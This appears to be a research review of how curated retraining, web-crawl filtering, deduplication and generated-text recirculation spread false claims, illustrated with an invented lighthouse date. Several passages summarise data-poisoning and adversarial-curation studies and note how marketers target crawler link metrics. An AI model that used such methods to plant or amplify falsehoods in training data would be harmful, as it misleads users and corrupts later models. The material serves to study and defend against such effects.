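Repeatedly retraining a model on selected text resembles reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way to tune chatbots towards answers that people rate highly. In that tuning, developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the original model. When there are many candidates to pick from, *t* rounds of picking and retraining give the same result as tuning with a penalty of strength 1/*t*. The equivalent penalty therefore weakens with every round, even though nobody has set out to tune the model.

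### Why preferred is not the same as true

The pickers in this loop can reward anything. If they recognise the right date and prefer it, curation spreads the truth as efficiently as it would spread an error. But most readers of a page about Port Ellery can't tell whether the lighthouse dates from 1871 or 1862, so they choose for other reasons. The rule above then implies that

change in the share of true text = covariance of truth and *e*^*r* / average of *e*^*r*

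The true date's share of pages grows if readers like the pages that give it more, on average, than the pages that don't, and shrinks if they like them less. The false date, 1862, can therefore spread even if nobody prefers it. Suppose 60 percent of pages give the true date, 1871, and the rest give 1862. A fifth of the 1871 pages are lively travel pieces, as are three fifths of the 1862 pages. If readers like travel pieces by an extra 0.5 and don't care about the date, the true date's share falls from 60 to 55 percent in one round. Eventually only travel pieces remain, and a third of them give the true date.

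Ferbach and colleagues saw a similar side effect with images. They used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes such as airplanes, cats and ships, and rewarded generated images for how confidently a separate classifier could label them. The reward did not specify a class, but the classifier was more confident about some classes than others. Over ten rounds, the class shares became increasingly unequal. When the reward was instead the probability that an image showed an airplane, the output collapsed to airplanes.

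Mixing in data from outside the loop (reference data) limits the damage. Ferbach and colleagues prove that the model stays within a fixed distance of the reference data if generated items make up less than 1/*K* of each training set, because picking one of *K* candidates can multiply an item's share by at most *K* in one round. By the same reasoning, if *s* is the generated share, a claim's share can grow to at most (1 − *s*)/(1 − *sK*) times its share of the reference data. With four candidates (*K* = 4) and 10 percent generated text, this factor is 1.5, so a false date in 20 percent of the reference text could reach at most 30 percent. With 20 percent generated text the limit is 80 percent, and with 25 percent the formula gives no limit. In the image experiment, the class shares stayed roughly equal when a third of the training data was generated.

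### Hostile pickers

Wei and Zhang (2025), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, added attackers, such as people hired by a rival company, who pick outputs according to a different reward. Ordinary users' average reward is still guaranteed to rise if the attackers' tastes correlate positively with theirs, but not if the correlation is negative.

In a test on the CIFAR-10 image dataset, ordinary users preferred the classes in a fixed order, with airplanes first, and attackers reversed 20 percent of the comparisons. When the attackers reversed comparisons at random, the model still produced a reasonable share of the two favourite classes. When they used an algorithm to find the most damaging comparisons to reverse, the model produced mainly the least popular classes. The images looked about as good as before, so a check on quality alone would have missed the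 attack.

Wei and Zhang conclude that adding real data is not a sufficient defence, because it moves the model towards the real data rather than towards what users want. For factual claims, though, that movement is useful if the real data are accurate, as when a developer wants the model to give the right date for a lighthouse.

### Tastes that follow the model

People may also come to like what they often see. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026) let users' preferences change along with the model. They represent each item as a list of features and users' taste as a preferred direction among those features. An item's reward depends on how well its features match that direction, multiplied by a strength τ. After each round, users' taste moves a fraction β of the way towards the average features of the new output.

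Without reference data, any one item can take over this system's output completely, and the users' taste then settles on that item. An early advantage decides which item takes over, but the theorem guarantees this only when the advantage is already large. For items with no features in common, the guarantee requires the leading item to start with more than 87.5 percent of the output and the users' taste to be close to it already.

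In their experiments, Wei and colleagues started with an image model whose output was about 10 percent airplanes and with users who preferred airplanes. After 20 rounds of training only on images the users picked, more than 95 percent of the output was airplanes. When the users initially preferred cats, the model moved towards cats instead.

With enough reference data, there is only one ending, whatever the starting point. The proof requires the generated share η to satisfy

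η(*L*ₚ + 2*L*_w) < 1, where *L*ₚ = 2*e*^2τ(2 + *e*^2τ) and *L*_w = 2τ*e*^4τ

This condition is sufficient but far from necessary. When two competing claims share no features, the reference data are balanced and there are many candidates, the same equations have an exact solution. In that case, there is a single ending only if η is at most 2/(2 + τ).

| Strength of preference τ | Users with a settled taste choose their favourite of two | The theorem guarantees one ending if the generated share is below | With two claims there is one ending up to |
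|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% of the time | 0.28% | 67% |
| 2 | 88% of the time | 0.003% | 50% |
| 5 | 99% of the time | one part in ten billion | 29% |

Wei and colleagues tested τ = 5 with 10 percent generated data, and the class shares stayed close to equal whether users initially preferred airplanes or cats. The theorem does not cover that setting, but the exact approach does, and it gives a limit of about 43 percent for ten classes. The runs were too short to show that tastes also converge, because with β = 0.01 users still keep about 82 percent of their original taste after 20 rounds.

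Changing tastes can produce lock-in even if the model never sharpens. Suppose a quarter of each round's text about the lighthouse is fresh, 55 percent of the fresh text gives 1871, and readers prefer whichever date they see more often, with τ = 2. The true date then settles at either 18 or 86 percent of the text. The false date can dominate whenever the fresh share is below about 38 percent. Sharpening the model by sampling at a temperature of 0.5 has nearly the same effect, with the true date settling at 17 or 87 percent.

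The choice of reference data matters as well as the amount. Wei and colleagues wanted each of four classes to keep at least 8 percent of the output while users preferred airplanes. When reference data was half of the training data and was split equally among all classes, those four each ended up with between 5.9 and 7.7 percent. When an algorithm chose the mix, all four stayed above 8 percent with reference data as only a third of the total. Similarly, a developer worried about obscure facts might preserve them better with a few local archives than with a much larger general collection.

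*Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* (2025) proves that repeated retraining still converges when the people selecting outputs disagree, provided the share of reference data is large enough. *When and How Human Curation Backfires* (2026) studies several models that train on one another's output, where well-meant selection for one model can have unwanted effects through another.

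### Filters and verifiers

Software does much of the selecting, and a filter designed to keep good text can remove rare text. Le compared several filters on models trained only on generated text. Keeping a random half of the output left 20 percent of the rare words after 12 rounds, while a filter that favoured text resembling a human reference sample left 2 percent. Favouring rare words preserved 56 percent of them but made the model's predictions of human text worse than random selection did, so variety alone does not indicate quality.

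Accumulating data does not prevent this kind of loss. In *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse*, Qiao, Du and colleagues (2026) studied organisations, such as hospitals, that can compare generated data only with their own records. In their mathematical model, a filter selects the samples closest to a local target, and the corpus keeps the original data and everything selected since. The average moves to the target and the variance falls to zero. No new real data are added, so the original batch makes up a shrinking share of the corpus.

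In an image experiment, Qiao and colleagues gave ten organisations unbalanced samples of CIFAR-10 and measured recall, the share of the real data's variety that the generated images cover. After ten rounds, recall was 0.48 with random selection, between 0.35 and 0.47 with three standard filters, and 0.57 and 0.58 with two methods that combined information from all ten organisations. A web filter could be similarly biased about lighthouses if all its reference pages came from the travel industry.

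A verifier, which checks generated items and rejects bad ones, can add real knowledge to the retraining loop. In *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025), a mathematical analysis based on linear regression, the verifier improved the model at first by removing noisy samples. But in the long run the model converged on the assumptions built into the verifier, so a biased verifier led it away from the truth. If the verifier is a language model that learned the wrong answer, 1862, from the same web pages, it will reject the right one.

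Filtering answers by the model's own confidence adds no outside knowledge. Sumit and colleagues kept the half of each round's answers that the model was most confident about. After five rounds, its average confidence had risen 4.6 percentage points above its accuracy. When they kept a random half instead, confidence and accuracy stayed within 0.3 points of each other. They ran the experiment with the confidence filter only once and treat the result as a warning. Other researchers have proved that a similar filter prevents collapse, so filtering to prevent collapse may worsen overconfidence.

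### Whether facts or only confidence change

Some earlier experiments found that repeated retraining can make a model less factually accurate while its text remains fluent. *SynthSentry* (2026) starts from this finding and proposes a detector for generated training data.

In Sumit and colleagues' five rounds of self-training, accuracy barely changed, and the model stayed about as good at giving right answers more confidence than wrong ones. The model started out calibrated, but its average confidence rose to 4.9 points above its accuracy. The researchers could correct most of this overconfidence by adjusting a single temperature setting, without knowing which answers were right.

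But this result provides little evidence about lock-in because the 600 test questions did not overlap with the training questions, so the test could not measure whether wrong answers to the training questions persisted. Every round produced answers to the same 3,000 questions, so the researchers could have tracked each wrong answer from one model to the next, but they did not report doing so.

### Following a false claim from one model to the next

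Most retraining studies measure averages over a whole model or corpus.

| Work | What selects the training data | What the researchers tracked | Did they follow particular claims? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Nothing | Variety, perplexity, image quality | No |
| Ferbach and colleagues | Simulated users | Reward, shares of image classes | No |
| Wei and Zhang | Users and attackers | Reward, shares of image classes | No |
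| Wei and colleagues | Users with changing tastes | Class shares, users' preferences | No |
| Qiao and colleagues | Filters with local reference data | Variety, image quality | No |
| Sumit and colleagues | Nothing, or the model's confidence | Accuracy, confidence, entropy | No |
| Le | Nothing, or various filters | Rare words, perplexity, accuracy on invented facts | Yes, for facts that had become outdated |

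Studies of particular false claims usually stop after one round of training. Tian and Rizoiu, and Slocum and colleagues, put false statements into training data and measured the models' answers. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) taught models five false facts, including one about Roman concrete, using 40,000 generated documents for each. None of these studies trained a second model on what the first one wrote. *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (2026) followed 540 invented claims as they circulated among AI agents that could talk and search a simulated web, but it did not involve retraining.

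Le comes closest, using 2,000 facts about a fictional world and changing them at a set rate. When the facts changed faster, successive models gave fewer right answers and more outdated ones. Models that inherited their predecessors' weights retained more facts when the world was stable, but repeated more outdated ones when it changed.

To explain this, Le uses an equation with three quantities: φ, the chance that fresh data supply a fact; σ, the chance that generated text passes it on; and *u*, the chance that it changes in a given round. The share of facts the model has right settles at

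φ / (1 − (1 − φ)σ(1 − *u*))

With φ = 0.3, σ = 0.9 and *u* = 0.1, the model gets about 69 percent of facts right and gives outdated answers for about 12 percent. If the world stopped changing, each further round would remove 37 percent of the outdated answers, so none of them would lock in. The equation assumes that the model learns the current value whenever fresh data include it, however many old copies remain. For the less common facts, the equation predicted the rates of correct and outdated answers to within three percentage points on average, so the assumption worked fairly well there. But the equation includes no selection that could favour the outdated value, and an outdated fact has no early popularity beyond what it gained from once being true.

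A planted falsehood may also fail to reach the next model. *Virus Infection Attack on LLMs* (2025) found that planted content made up less than 0.1 percent of the text that models trained on it then generated, because the prompts rarely touched on the subject. This protects a model trained on a broad sample of generated text, but it offers less protection on a minor subject such as the Port Ellery lighthouse, where a tiny share of all generated text could still be most of the text about it.

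## How web pages are chosen for a training corpus

In the retraining experiments, one simple rule determined which texts reached the next model. Developers of real models choose web pages in many steps, most of which don't consider popularity. A widely repeated claim can still gain a larger share of the training data, depending on how each step handles copies, rewordings and writing style.

A training corpus has no feed, but it has a rough counterpart to the virality weight λ. λ would be 1 if a page with twice as many links, votes or copies got twice the weight in the corpus, and 0 if popularity had no effect on a page's weight. Developers don't report this number, but their papers often show whether a selection step raises or lowers it.

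People often pass on a claim by writing a new page, so some claims get more weight than others even when every page is weighted equally. If twenty pages reword the false date for the Port Ellery lighthouse, a corpus that includes each page once still includes the date twenty times.

### Reddit votes

Popularity once directly determined which pages a model learned from. For GPT-2, released in 2019, OpenAI collected pages that Reddit users had linked to in posts with a score of at least three. *A Critical Analysis of the Largest Source for Generative AI Training Data* (Baack, 2024) describes a later imitation, OpenWebText2, which used Reddit links up to April 2020. The research group EleutherAI then trained a classifier to find pages in Common Crawl that resembled OpenWebText2, so Reddit votes influenced the choice of pages that no Reddit user had shared. Baack objects that Reddit's users are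 too similar to one another to judge quality.

Even then, λ was well below 1 among the included pages, because a link with three points counted as much as one with three thousand. Current pipelines mostly score the text itself. Ostendorff (2026) reports in *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data* that, after crawling, production pipelines use link or social data only in domain blocklists and in some collections that start from links on social media.

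### Crawling by links

Links still matter at the crawling stage. Common Crawl ranks sites by harmonic centrality, which Common Crawl defines as

*H*(*v*) = sum of 1/*d*(*v*, *u*) over all other sites *u*

Here *d* is the number of links on the shortest path between the two sites. If three sites link to a site directly and ten more are two links away, its score is 3 + 10 × ½ = 8. A higher score makes the crawler more likely to visit a site and to fetch more of its pages.

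Common Crawl's staff told Baack in 2023 that every page inherits its domain's score. New links to the travel page about Port Ellery therefore help it mainly by raising the travel site's score. A viral page on an obscure site gains little and can score lower than an unread page on a well-connected site. Crawling raises λ for sites more than for individual claims.

The advantage of well-connected sites is also limited. Common Crawl notes that highly ranked domains tend to be underrepresented because its crawler obeys site owners' restrictions and avoids overloading servers. But the rankings change slowly. Ostendorff found correlations of at least 0.85 between rankings up to about 15 months apart.

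Ostendorff also checked whether the crawler covers good sites more fully. Across 5.7 million hosts, the correlation between how much of a host the crawler had fetched and the share of its pages that passed a quality filter was −0.08. Ostendorff estimated that in each of six crawls, the crawler had discovered tens of millions of good pages but not fetched them. Many were on the sites of national and regional newspapers and scholarly repositories, which could plausibly hold independent evidence about a harbour. Crawling can therefore reduce the fresh share even when it does not favour the false claim.

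Marketers have noticed the role of links. In *How SEOs Are Using Common Crawl's Web Graph Data for AI Ranking*, Burns (2026) describes a free tool that lets them track a site's centrality, and suggests that one link from a site in the web's core could help more than dozens from isolated sites. But harmonic centrality is harder to inflate with networks of spam pages than PageRank, the measure behind Google's original search engine.

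A crawler could also ignore links when deciding what to fetch first. *Craw4LLM* (2025) proposes prioritizing pages by a quality classifier's scores, which correlate poorly with the number of links to a page. This would lower λ at the crawling stage, but from the start it would favor the kinds of pages the classifier scores highly.

### Extraction and rules about form

The report on *Olmo 3* (2025), a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, gives the number of web documents left after each step:

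| Step | Documents left |
|---|---|
| Collect pages from 104 crawls, up to the end of 2024 | 252.6 billion |
| Apply rules on web address, length, symbols, repetition and language | 38.8 billion |
| Remove exact copies | 12.8 billion |
| Remove near-copies | 9.8 billion |
| Remove repeated passages | 9.7 billion |
| Select the final mixture | 3.15 billion |

Extraction turns each page into plain text. After that, the pipeline evaluates the text without counting links to the page, so the page's popularity has less influence.

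The next rules mostly concern the form of the text. *GneissWeb* (2025) lists similar rules from FineWeb, a widely used open corpus from the company Hugging Face. FineWeb drops a page if at least 67 percent of its lines are shorter than 30 characters, or if no more than 12 percent end with a punctuation mark. A travel article that gives 1862 would pass easily, while a bare list of lighthouses and their dates might be dropped even if every date were right.

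Scanned records can be left out for other reasons. Common Crawl rarely collects PDFs, so *Olmo 3*'s developers gathered 238 million of them separately, starting mainly from academic sites. They later removed documents that were more than 30 percent tables or more than 20 percent numbers. The harbour ledger that gives the true date, 1871, would probably fail both tests. The rules can therefore remove the independent evidence that would correct a popular error, even though they don't favour popular claims.

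### Deduplication

Deduplication lowers λ more clearly than any other step. *Olmo 3*'s developers first removed exact copies, which eliminated 67 percent of the remaining documents. They then searched for near-copies, such as articles that differ only in their headers, and removed 23 percent of what was left. Finally, they removed repeated passages of at least 500 bytes, roughly 80 words, while keeping at least one copy. A copied sentence about 1862 would be too short for this last step to remove.

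The developers kept the most recently crawled page from each group of near-copies. If the travel site corrects 1862 to 1871 and leaves the rest of the page alone, the corrected version replaces the old one. But the rule could also replace a historian's original article with a later copy in which someone has changed the date.

FineWeb's developers instead removed duplicates within each monthly crawl separately, so the same page can enter the corpus once per crawl. According to Baack, about half the addresses in a monthly crawl had appeared in earlier ones, partly because top sites always score highly. The repeated copies give extra weight to long-lived pages on central sites. *FineWeb2* (2025) explains that the developers chose this method because removing every duplicate increases the relative share of unique pages, many of which are low quality.

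None of these methods reliably removes rewordings. Semantic deduplication comes closer, because it converts each document into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and removes documents whose numbers are very similar. *MobileLLM-R2* (2026) removed both exact copies and semantic duplicates from a pool of overlapping sources, which reduced the number of tokens by 11.6 percent. *ManufactuBERT* (2025) applied both ordinary and semantic deduplication to FineWeb pages about manufacturing and removed about 80 percent of them.

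On a subject like Port Ellery, the semantic method might reduce twenty rewordings of the travel page to a few. But a page that gives 1871 could also be very close in meaning to one that gives 1862, and the method would then keep one without checking which date was right.

### Classifiers that prefer certain kinds of text

Most pipelines next score each page with a quality classifier, usually fastText, a fast program that developers train on examples of good and bad text. *Olmo 3*'s good examples came from OpenHermes-2.5 and UltraChat, which consist largely of generated answers and dialogues; WildChat, which contains people's conversations with ChatGPT; and ELI5, which contains explanations from a Reddit forum. The bad examples were ordinary web pages.

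This follows the recipe of DataComp-LM (DCLM), an open project for comparing training data. According to *Train a Unified Multimodal Data Quality Classifier with Synthetic Data* (2025), DCLM's classifier was trained with generated instruction data as good examples and original web text as bad ones. Such a classifier would probably give higher scores to pages that resemble a chatbot's answers, including those a chatbot wrote.

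FineWeb-Edu is a selection of educational pages from FineWeb. Its developers had the model Llama 3 70B rate pages for educational value, then trained a smaller classifier to predict the ratings. Keeping only pages with a score of at least 3 out of 5 reduced FineWeb from about 15 trillion tokens to 1.3 trillion.

*It's All Training* (2026), which introduces the generated corpus SYNTH, scored 100 English documents from each of several corpora with this classifier. SYNTH averaged 2.23, against 1.64 for FineWiki, which is drawn from Wikipedia, and 1.49 for Common Corpus. The gap between SYNTH and FineWiki is much larger than the sampling error. But SYNTH's makers designed it to teach models, and its documents combine a question, reasoning and an answer. The test does not compare human and generated pages on the same subject, and the averages, all below 3, don't show how many pages from each corpus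 would pass.

*One Model Is Not a Crowd* (2026) found, by contrast, that generated online comments mostly received medium quality scores, while human comments ranged more widely. A filter that removed only the lowest-scoring text would therefore favour the generated comments, but one that kept only the highest-scoring text might favour the human ones. The paper also found that standard filters favour structured, informative text over ordinary social conversation.

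Even a moderate preference for generated text could matter. If 24 percent of pages contain generated text, as Visokay and colleagues estimated for August 2026, and a filter keeps those pages twice as often as the others, they would make up about 39 percent of what remained. Popular claims would not necessarily gain share, since this kind of classifier does not count links or copies. A false date gains share if the pages that give it are better written than the pages that give the true one, as in the earlier example of readers who liked lively travel pieces.

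Some scores reflect features that have little to do with accuracy. Ostendorff found that DCLM's classifier gave non-English hosts a median score of 0.29, compared with 0.0005 for English hosts, although its developers had trained it on English text. Other filters classify individual lines. *FinerWeb-10BT* (2025) used GPT-4o mini to label the lines of 20,000 FineWeb documents as clean or as one of several kinds of low-quality text, then trained a classifier to apply the labels more widely. That classifier would presumably label a fluent sentence with the wrong date as clean.

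### Repeating pages with many copies

Some developers remove duplicates, then use the number of copies to decide how often to repeat the remaining one in training. This raises λ again and is the clearest case of popularity weighting in recent corpora. The last column below is based on the schedule in *K2-V2* (2025), the report on another open model.

| Copies on the web | Weight without deduplication | Weight if one copy stays | Weight in K2-V2 |
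|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 50 | 50 | 1 | 5 |
| 500 | 500 | 1 | 8 |
| 5,000 | 5,000 | 1 | 10 |

Suppose one page gives the correct date, 1871, and twenty differently worded pages give a false one, 1862. Other sites have copied five of those twenty pages ten times each, so 70 pages on the web give the false date. Keeping one copy of each page reduces the false date's lead from 70 to 1 to 20 to 1. K2-V2's page weights would then raise it to 40 to 1. Pages with at least two copies supply about 65 percent of the English web text in K2-V2's mixture.

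K2-V2's developers treat the number of copies as an indirect sign of quality, so they use a few fixed levels instead of the exact count. *xGen-small Technical Report* (2025) also describes using the number of copies, along with classifiers, to decide which documents to keep. *Fine PT-PT Web* (2026), a corpus of European Portuguese, includes optional weights proportional to the number of copies, with a cap for very large groups. Below the cap, this is close to λ = 1.

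The evidence that copying indicates quality is mixed. In *FineWeb2*, both unique pages and the most copied pages failed the filters unusually often. *FineWeb2* therefore repeated moderately copied pages the most, giving a weight of 10 to the group that failed least and a weight of 1 to groups that failed more often than average. *Olmo 3* discarded the same signal and instead repeated pages with high classifier scores.

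### Machine rewriting

Developers increasingly use language models to rewrite web pages before training on them. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) describes this as a shift away from merely filtering text. *BeyondWeb* (2025) attributes the interest in this to a shortage of good web text and recommends rewriting high-quality sources in varied styles.

Mixing rewritten text with natural text can save a lot of computation. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) reports on more than 1,000 trained models. With large amounts of data, models trained on one third rewritten and two thirds natural text reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster than models trained on natural text alone. Training on rewritten text alone was no faster, and training on generated textbooks alone gave worse results.

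If a rewriter treats all pages alike and changes no facts, the ratio of claims for 1862 to claims for 1871 stays the same. But rewriting usually follows selection, so it multiplies whatever claims the earlier steps favoured. It also produces the varied wording that made models learn false claims more deeply in Slocum and colleagues' experiments. If rewriting comes after deduplication, nothing merges the new versions. A developer could use the same method to multiply a page from the harbour archive, but would first have to know that the page was worth multiplying.

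### The final mixture

The last step decides how much of each source the model sees. These are the figures for the main pretraining stage of *Olmo 3*, where the number of passes is the source's tokens in the mixture divided by its tokens in the original pool:

| Source | Share of the mixture | Average passes |
|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 76.1% | 0.55 |
| Academic PDFs | 13.6% | 0.83 |
| Computer code | 6.9% | 3.0 |
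| Mathematical web pages | 2.6% | 4.5 |
| arXiv papers | 0.9% | 2.4 |
| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | 0.04% | 0.68 |

At this stage, Olmo 3's training data included Wikipedia less than once on average and mathematical pages more than four times, even though one might expect a developer to repeat an encyclopaedia to strengthen reliable facts.

The developers chose the proportions by training many small models on different mixtures and measuring how well each predicted the answers to benchmark questions. They then calculated which mixture should do best. This procedure doesn't directly favor popular pages. It also gives developers no reason to protect facts that aren't covered by benchmarks, such as when a minor lighthouse was built.

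Experiments with link data don't support including only popular sites. In *Hubs or Fringes*, Badoni, Chen and Wang (2026) trained 1.4-billion-parameter models on pages from well-connected sites, from poorly connected ones, and from both. Models trained on an equal mixture averaged 41.4 percent across 23 tasks, compared with 39.8 percent for uniform sampling. Pages from poorly connected sites improved results on science and factual knowledge. Selecting pages by a measure similar to PageRank did not help.

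### Keeping generated errors out

Developers have several ways to limit generated text, but few of them check whether a claim is true.

| Check | What it examines | A well-written page that gives 1862 |
|---|---|---|
| Rules about form | Line length, punctuation, repetition | Passes |
| Quality classifier | Resemblance to good examples | Probably scores well |
| Detector | Signs of machine writing | Fails if a model wrote it, passes if a person copied the date |
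| Contamination test | Statistics of a whole batch of text | Passes unless the whole batch looks generated |
| Date cut-off | When the crawler fetched the page | Fails only if it is too recent |
| Factuality score | Whether a scoring model accepts the claims | Depends on what that model has learned |

In *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse*, Drayson, Yilmaz and Lampos (2025) used a detector to set sampling weights. The detector assigns each text a probability *q* of being machine-written, and the text's chance of selection is proportional to (1 − *q*)^*b*, where *b* corrects for the detector's tendency to label too much text as generated. Texts that are probably machine-written become rare in the training data but don't disappear.

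The best detector correctly classified about 95 percent of texts of the kinds it was trained on, and 86 percent when the subjects were new and the generated text came from GPT-4, which was not in its training data. Text from the much newer models of 2026 may be harder to detect. Suppose 24 percent of pages were generated and the detector correctly classified 86 percent of both human and generated pages. Discarding every flagged page would then reduce the generated share to about 5 percent, but would also remove 14 percent of the human pages.

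Drayson and colleagues fine-tuned two small models over nine rounds of retraining, and the weights prevented collapse. With equal amounts of human and generated text, the models did better than with a perfect detector that removed all generated text, because some of that text was useful. The researchers measured writing quality and how well the models predicted human text, but not whether the text was true.

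For Port Ellery, such a detector would miss an average of about three of twenty generated pages with the false date, and would keep the one true page 86 percent of the time. The false date would probably still appear on more pages than the true one, but by a much smaller margin. If hotel owners had typed the false date into their own pages, even a perfect detector would not flag those pages, because they are human writing and the detector identifies who wrote the text, not where the claim came from.

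A contamination test instead examines a whole batch of documents. *SynthSentry* combines measures of vocabulary variety, the frequency of rare word sequences, and how much three small language models disagree about how predictable the text is. It then measures how far the batch is from a reference sample of clean text. In small tests on individual documents, a generated document scored as more suspicious than a human-written one 81 to 97 percent of the time, depending on which model wrote it.

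The false alarm rate depended heavily on how the researchers set the threshold. They aimed for 5 percent, but a simple threshold flagged 21 percent of clean encyclopaedic, legal and clinical texts. A threshold based on a separate sample of clean text lowered the rate to between 4 and 7 percent across all types of text. Most of these texts came from templates, so the rates may differ on real documents.

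The full test took about 3,700 to 7,000 processor-hours per billion tokens on a single core. At that rate, a corpus the size of Olmo 3's would need at least 2,500 years of processor time. Applying the three language models only to borderline batches cut processor time by about 62 percent. Graphics processors would presumably cut it far more, but the researchers had none to test. In a small experiment, discarding 75 percent of the batches also removed two or three of the eight true facts in the text.

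Date cut-offs are easy to apply, and a cut-off before late 2022 is very effective at excluding chatbot output. But a corpus that stops there excludes every later discovery about the lighthouse as well as new errors. The crawls for *Olmo 3* end in December 2024, two years after ChatGPT appeared, so its cut-off does little to exclude chatbot output. Its copy of Wikipedia is older, from March 2023.

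Provenance records could in principle show that twenty pages depend on one source. Existing corpora record simpler things, such as a page's address, its crawl date and sometimes the number of copies. *Fine PT-PT Web*'s software can also keep all the duplicates and label each with its group, which would let a researcher trace how an article spread. But these labels don't connect a reworded page to its source or show where a hotel owner found a date.

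Factuality scores, such as those in JD.com's pipeline, are the only check here that directly assesses whether a page is true. But a scoring model that has learned a popular error and not the correct fact may give a lower score to a page that corrects the error. A fair test would use pairs of pages that differ only in an obscure date and count how often the correct page scores higher.

### What leading laboratories don't publish

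The most detailed records come from open models, but the companies behind the most widely used chatbots reveal much less. Baack found in 2024 that leading companies increasingly withheld information about their pretraining data, citing competition. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI also had their own crawlers, so their priorities may differ from Common Crawl's. Companies may leave out details even of the steps they describe. Meta, for instance, has said that it used a quality classifier for Llama 3 but has not released the details of its training. OpenAI has since published a summary of GPT-6 Astra's training content, but outsiders cannot use it to count how often a claim appears.

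Outsiders therefore can't tell how much weight these companies give to links, copies or visits, how much generated text they remove, or how often they repeat text from favoured sources. A company with a search engine and a large staff might check facts better than any open project does. It might also rely more on popularity, since it has more data about what people read.

Open corpora are still a reasonable guide to the methods developers use. These corpora share much of their raw material and many of their tools. The mixture for *MobileLLM-R2*, for example, draws on the Olmo 3, DCLM and FineWeb-Edu corpora, and Olmo 3's filters closely follow DCLM's. The way one classifier scores pages can therefore affect several models that seem independent. But open corpora can't show the proportions in a commercial one, and developers handle duplicates so differently that the effective λ probably varies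 widely even among open models.

The greatest advantage of open pipelines such as Olmo 3's is that researchers can inspect them. For a set of disputed facts, they could count the pages on each side before and after every step to measure which steps favour popular claims. The published figures count documents and tokens, so they show that Olmo 3's pipeline removed about 99 percent of the pages it started with, but not whether it kept a larger share of the pages making true claims or of those making false ones.

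## Experiments in which generated articles return as source material

Several research teams have simulated the faster route, in which generated text returns as source material and no model is retrained. Without retraining, following a single claim from one article to the next takes little compute.

### Twelve facts over five rounds

Liu's October 2026 experiment is the closest look at individual false claims. Liu took twelve facts, mostly from datasets for testing fact-checking software, and made a false version of each by changing one detail. For instance, NASA held a Mars briefing in Washington in September 2015, and the false version moves it to Houston. Others change a birth year or swap one rocket for another.

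Kimi-K2.6, Qwen3.8-Flash, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and GLM-5.3-Flash each wrote the articles for a separate simulated community. In every round, two writers running on the same model each received twelve items and wrote a short article for a general audience. Six of the items gave the false version, two gave the true one, and two supplied shared background. Liu varied what filled the last two slots.

Each community had a single history for the first two rounds. Liu then split it into two branches for rounds three to five. In the recirculation branch, the two variable slots held the articles that the same branch had published in the previous round. In the replacement branch, they held outside items, three false for every true one, padded to the same length. The branches were otherwise the same, so a difference between their articles shows the effect of reusing generated text instead of outside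 text.

The final round produced 96 articles in each branch. GLM labelled them all, and Qwen labelled them again independently.

| Articles out of 96 that | GLM's labels: replacement | GLM's labels: recirculation | Qwen's labels: replacement | Qwen's labels: recirculation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contain the complete false claim | 85 | 92 | 79 | 84 |
| Contain it and do not reject it | 70 | 74 | 64 | 66 |
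| Endorse it | 22 | 14 | 19 | 9 |
| Explicitly reject it | 15 | 18 | 15 | 18 |
| Adopt the true version | 25 | 22 | 23 | 22 |

With recirculation, more articles contained the false claim and fewer endorsed it.

### Present but not endorsed

An article can contain a false claim without endorsing it. Suppose four writers describe the Port Ellery lighthouse:

- "The lighthouse dates from 1862" endorses the false date.
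- "Some guides say 1862 and others 1871" contains the false date but takes no side.
- "The lighthouse dates from 1871, not 1862" contains the false date and rejects it.
- "The lighthouse dates from 1871" leaves the false date out.

A fact-checker who counted only endorsements would score the last three sentences the same, but the second gives the next writer the date 1862 without marking it as wrong. That writer can keep the qualifier "some guides say", shorten it or drop it. A writer who has seen only the fourth sentence has no false date to repeat.

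Articles that mentioned a claim without endorsing or rejecting it were more common in the recirculation branch. There were 60 such articles, compared with 48 in the replacement branch, based on subtracting endorsements from unrejected claims in GLM's labels. The same calculation with Qwen's labels gives 57 and 45. For the NASA briefing, the number of articles that mentioned Houston without rejecting it rose from six of eight in the replacement branch to all eight in the recirculation branch, while endorsements fell from two to none.

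One possible explanation is that a returned article often described a dispute between the two versions, while each outside replacement gave only one. A writer in the recirculation branch would then see the false version more often, but already attributed to other people.

Cautious wording may not help much in training either. Slocum and colleagues trained models on documents labelled as false, and the models still learned plausible falsehoods from them.

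### How firm the result is

Only the rise in complete false claims, 7.3 percentage points (95 percent interval 2.1 to 13.5), is clearly different from zero. The estimated change is +4.2 points for unrejected claims (interval −4.2 to +11.5) and −8.3 points for endorsements (−22.9 to +6.3). The intervals are wide mainly because there are only twelve facts, and Liu rightly treats the fact, not the article, as the unit of evidence. When Liu repeated the experiment with four of the facts and two of the models, endorsements fell again, from seven of 16 articles to three.

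Most of the change came from Kimi, whose articles with the complete false claim rose from 17 to 23 of 24. That accounts for six of the seven additional articles in GLM's labels. In Qwen's labels, the other three models' combined count fell from 65 to 63. Kimi's count also had the most room to rise. DeepSeek had already included the false claim in all 24 of its replacement articles, by either set of labels, so recirculation could not have raised its count.

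The results also varied by fact. In GLM's labels, unrejected claims became more common for five facts, became less common for two, and stayed the same for five. For four of the five unchanged facts, unrejected claims were already in at least seven of eight articles.

The labels are also uncertain because GLM and Qwen wrote half of the articles they labeled. Liu reviewed the rules and a sample of the labels by hand. The two models usually agreed, but their labels could differ widely depending on what they counted as the complete claim. For a false claim about a court's vote on Wisconsin ballots, GLM labeled all 16 final articles as stating the claim without rejecting it, while Qwen labeled only six that way.

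Liu also tested whether the false detail in a returned article causes the next writer to repeat it. Liu replaced the detail in the round-two articles with a vague phrase of the same length, changing "place the event in Houston" to "place it in one location". GLM and DeepSeek then wrote new articles from the edited and the original versions.

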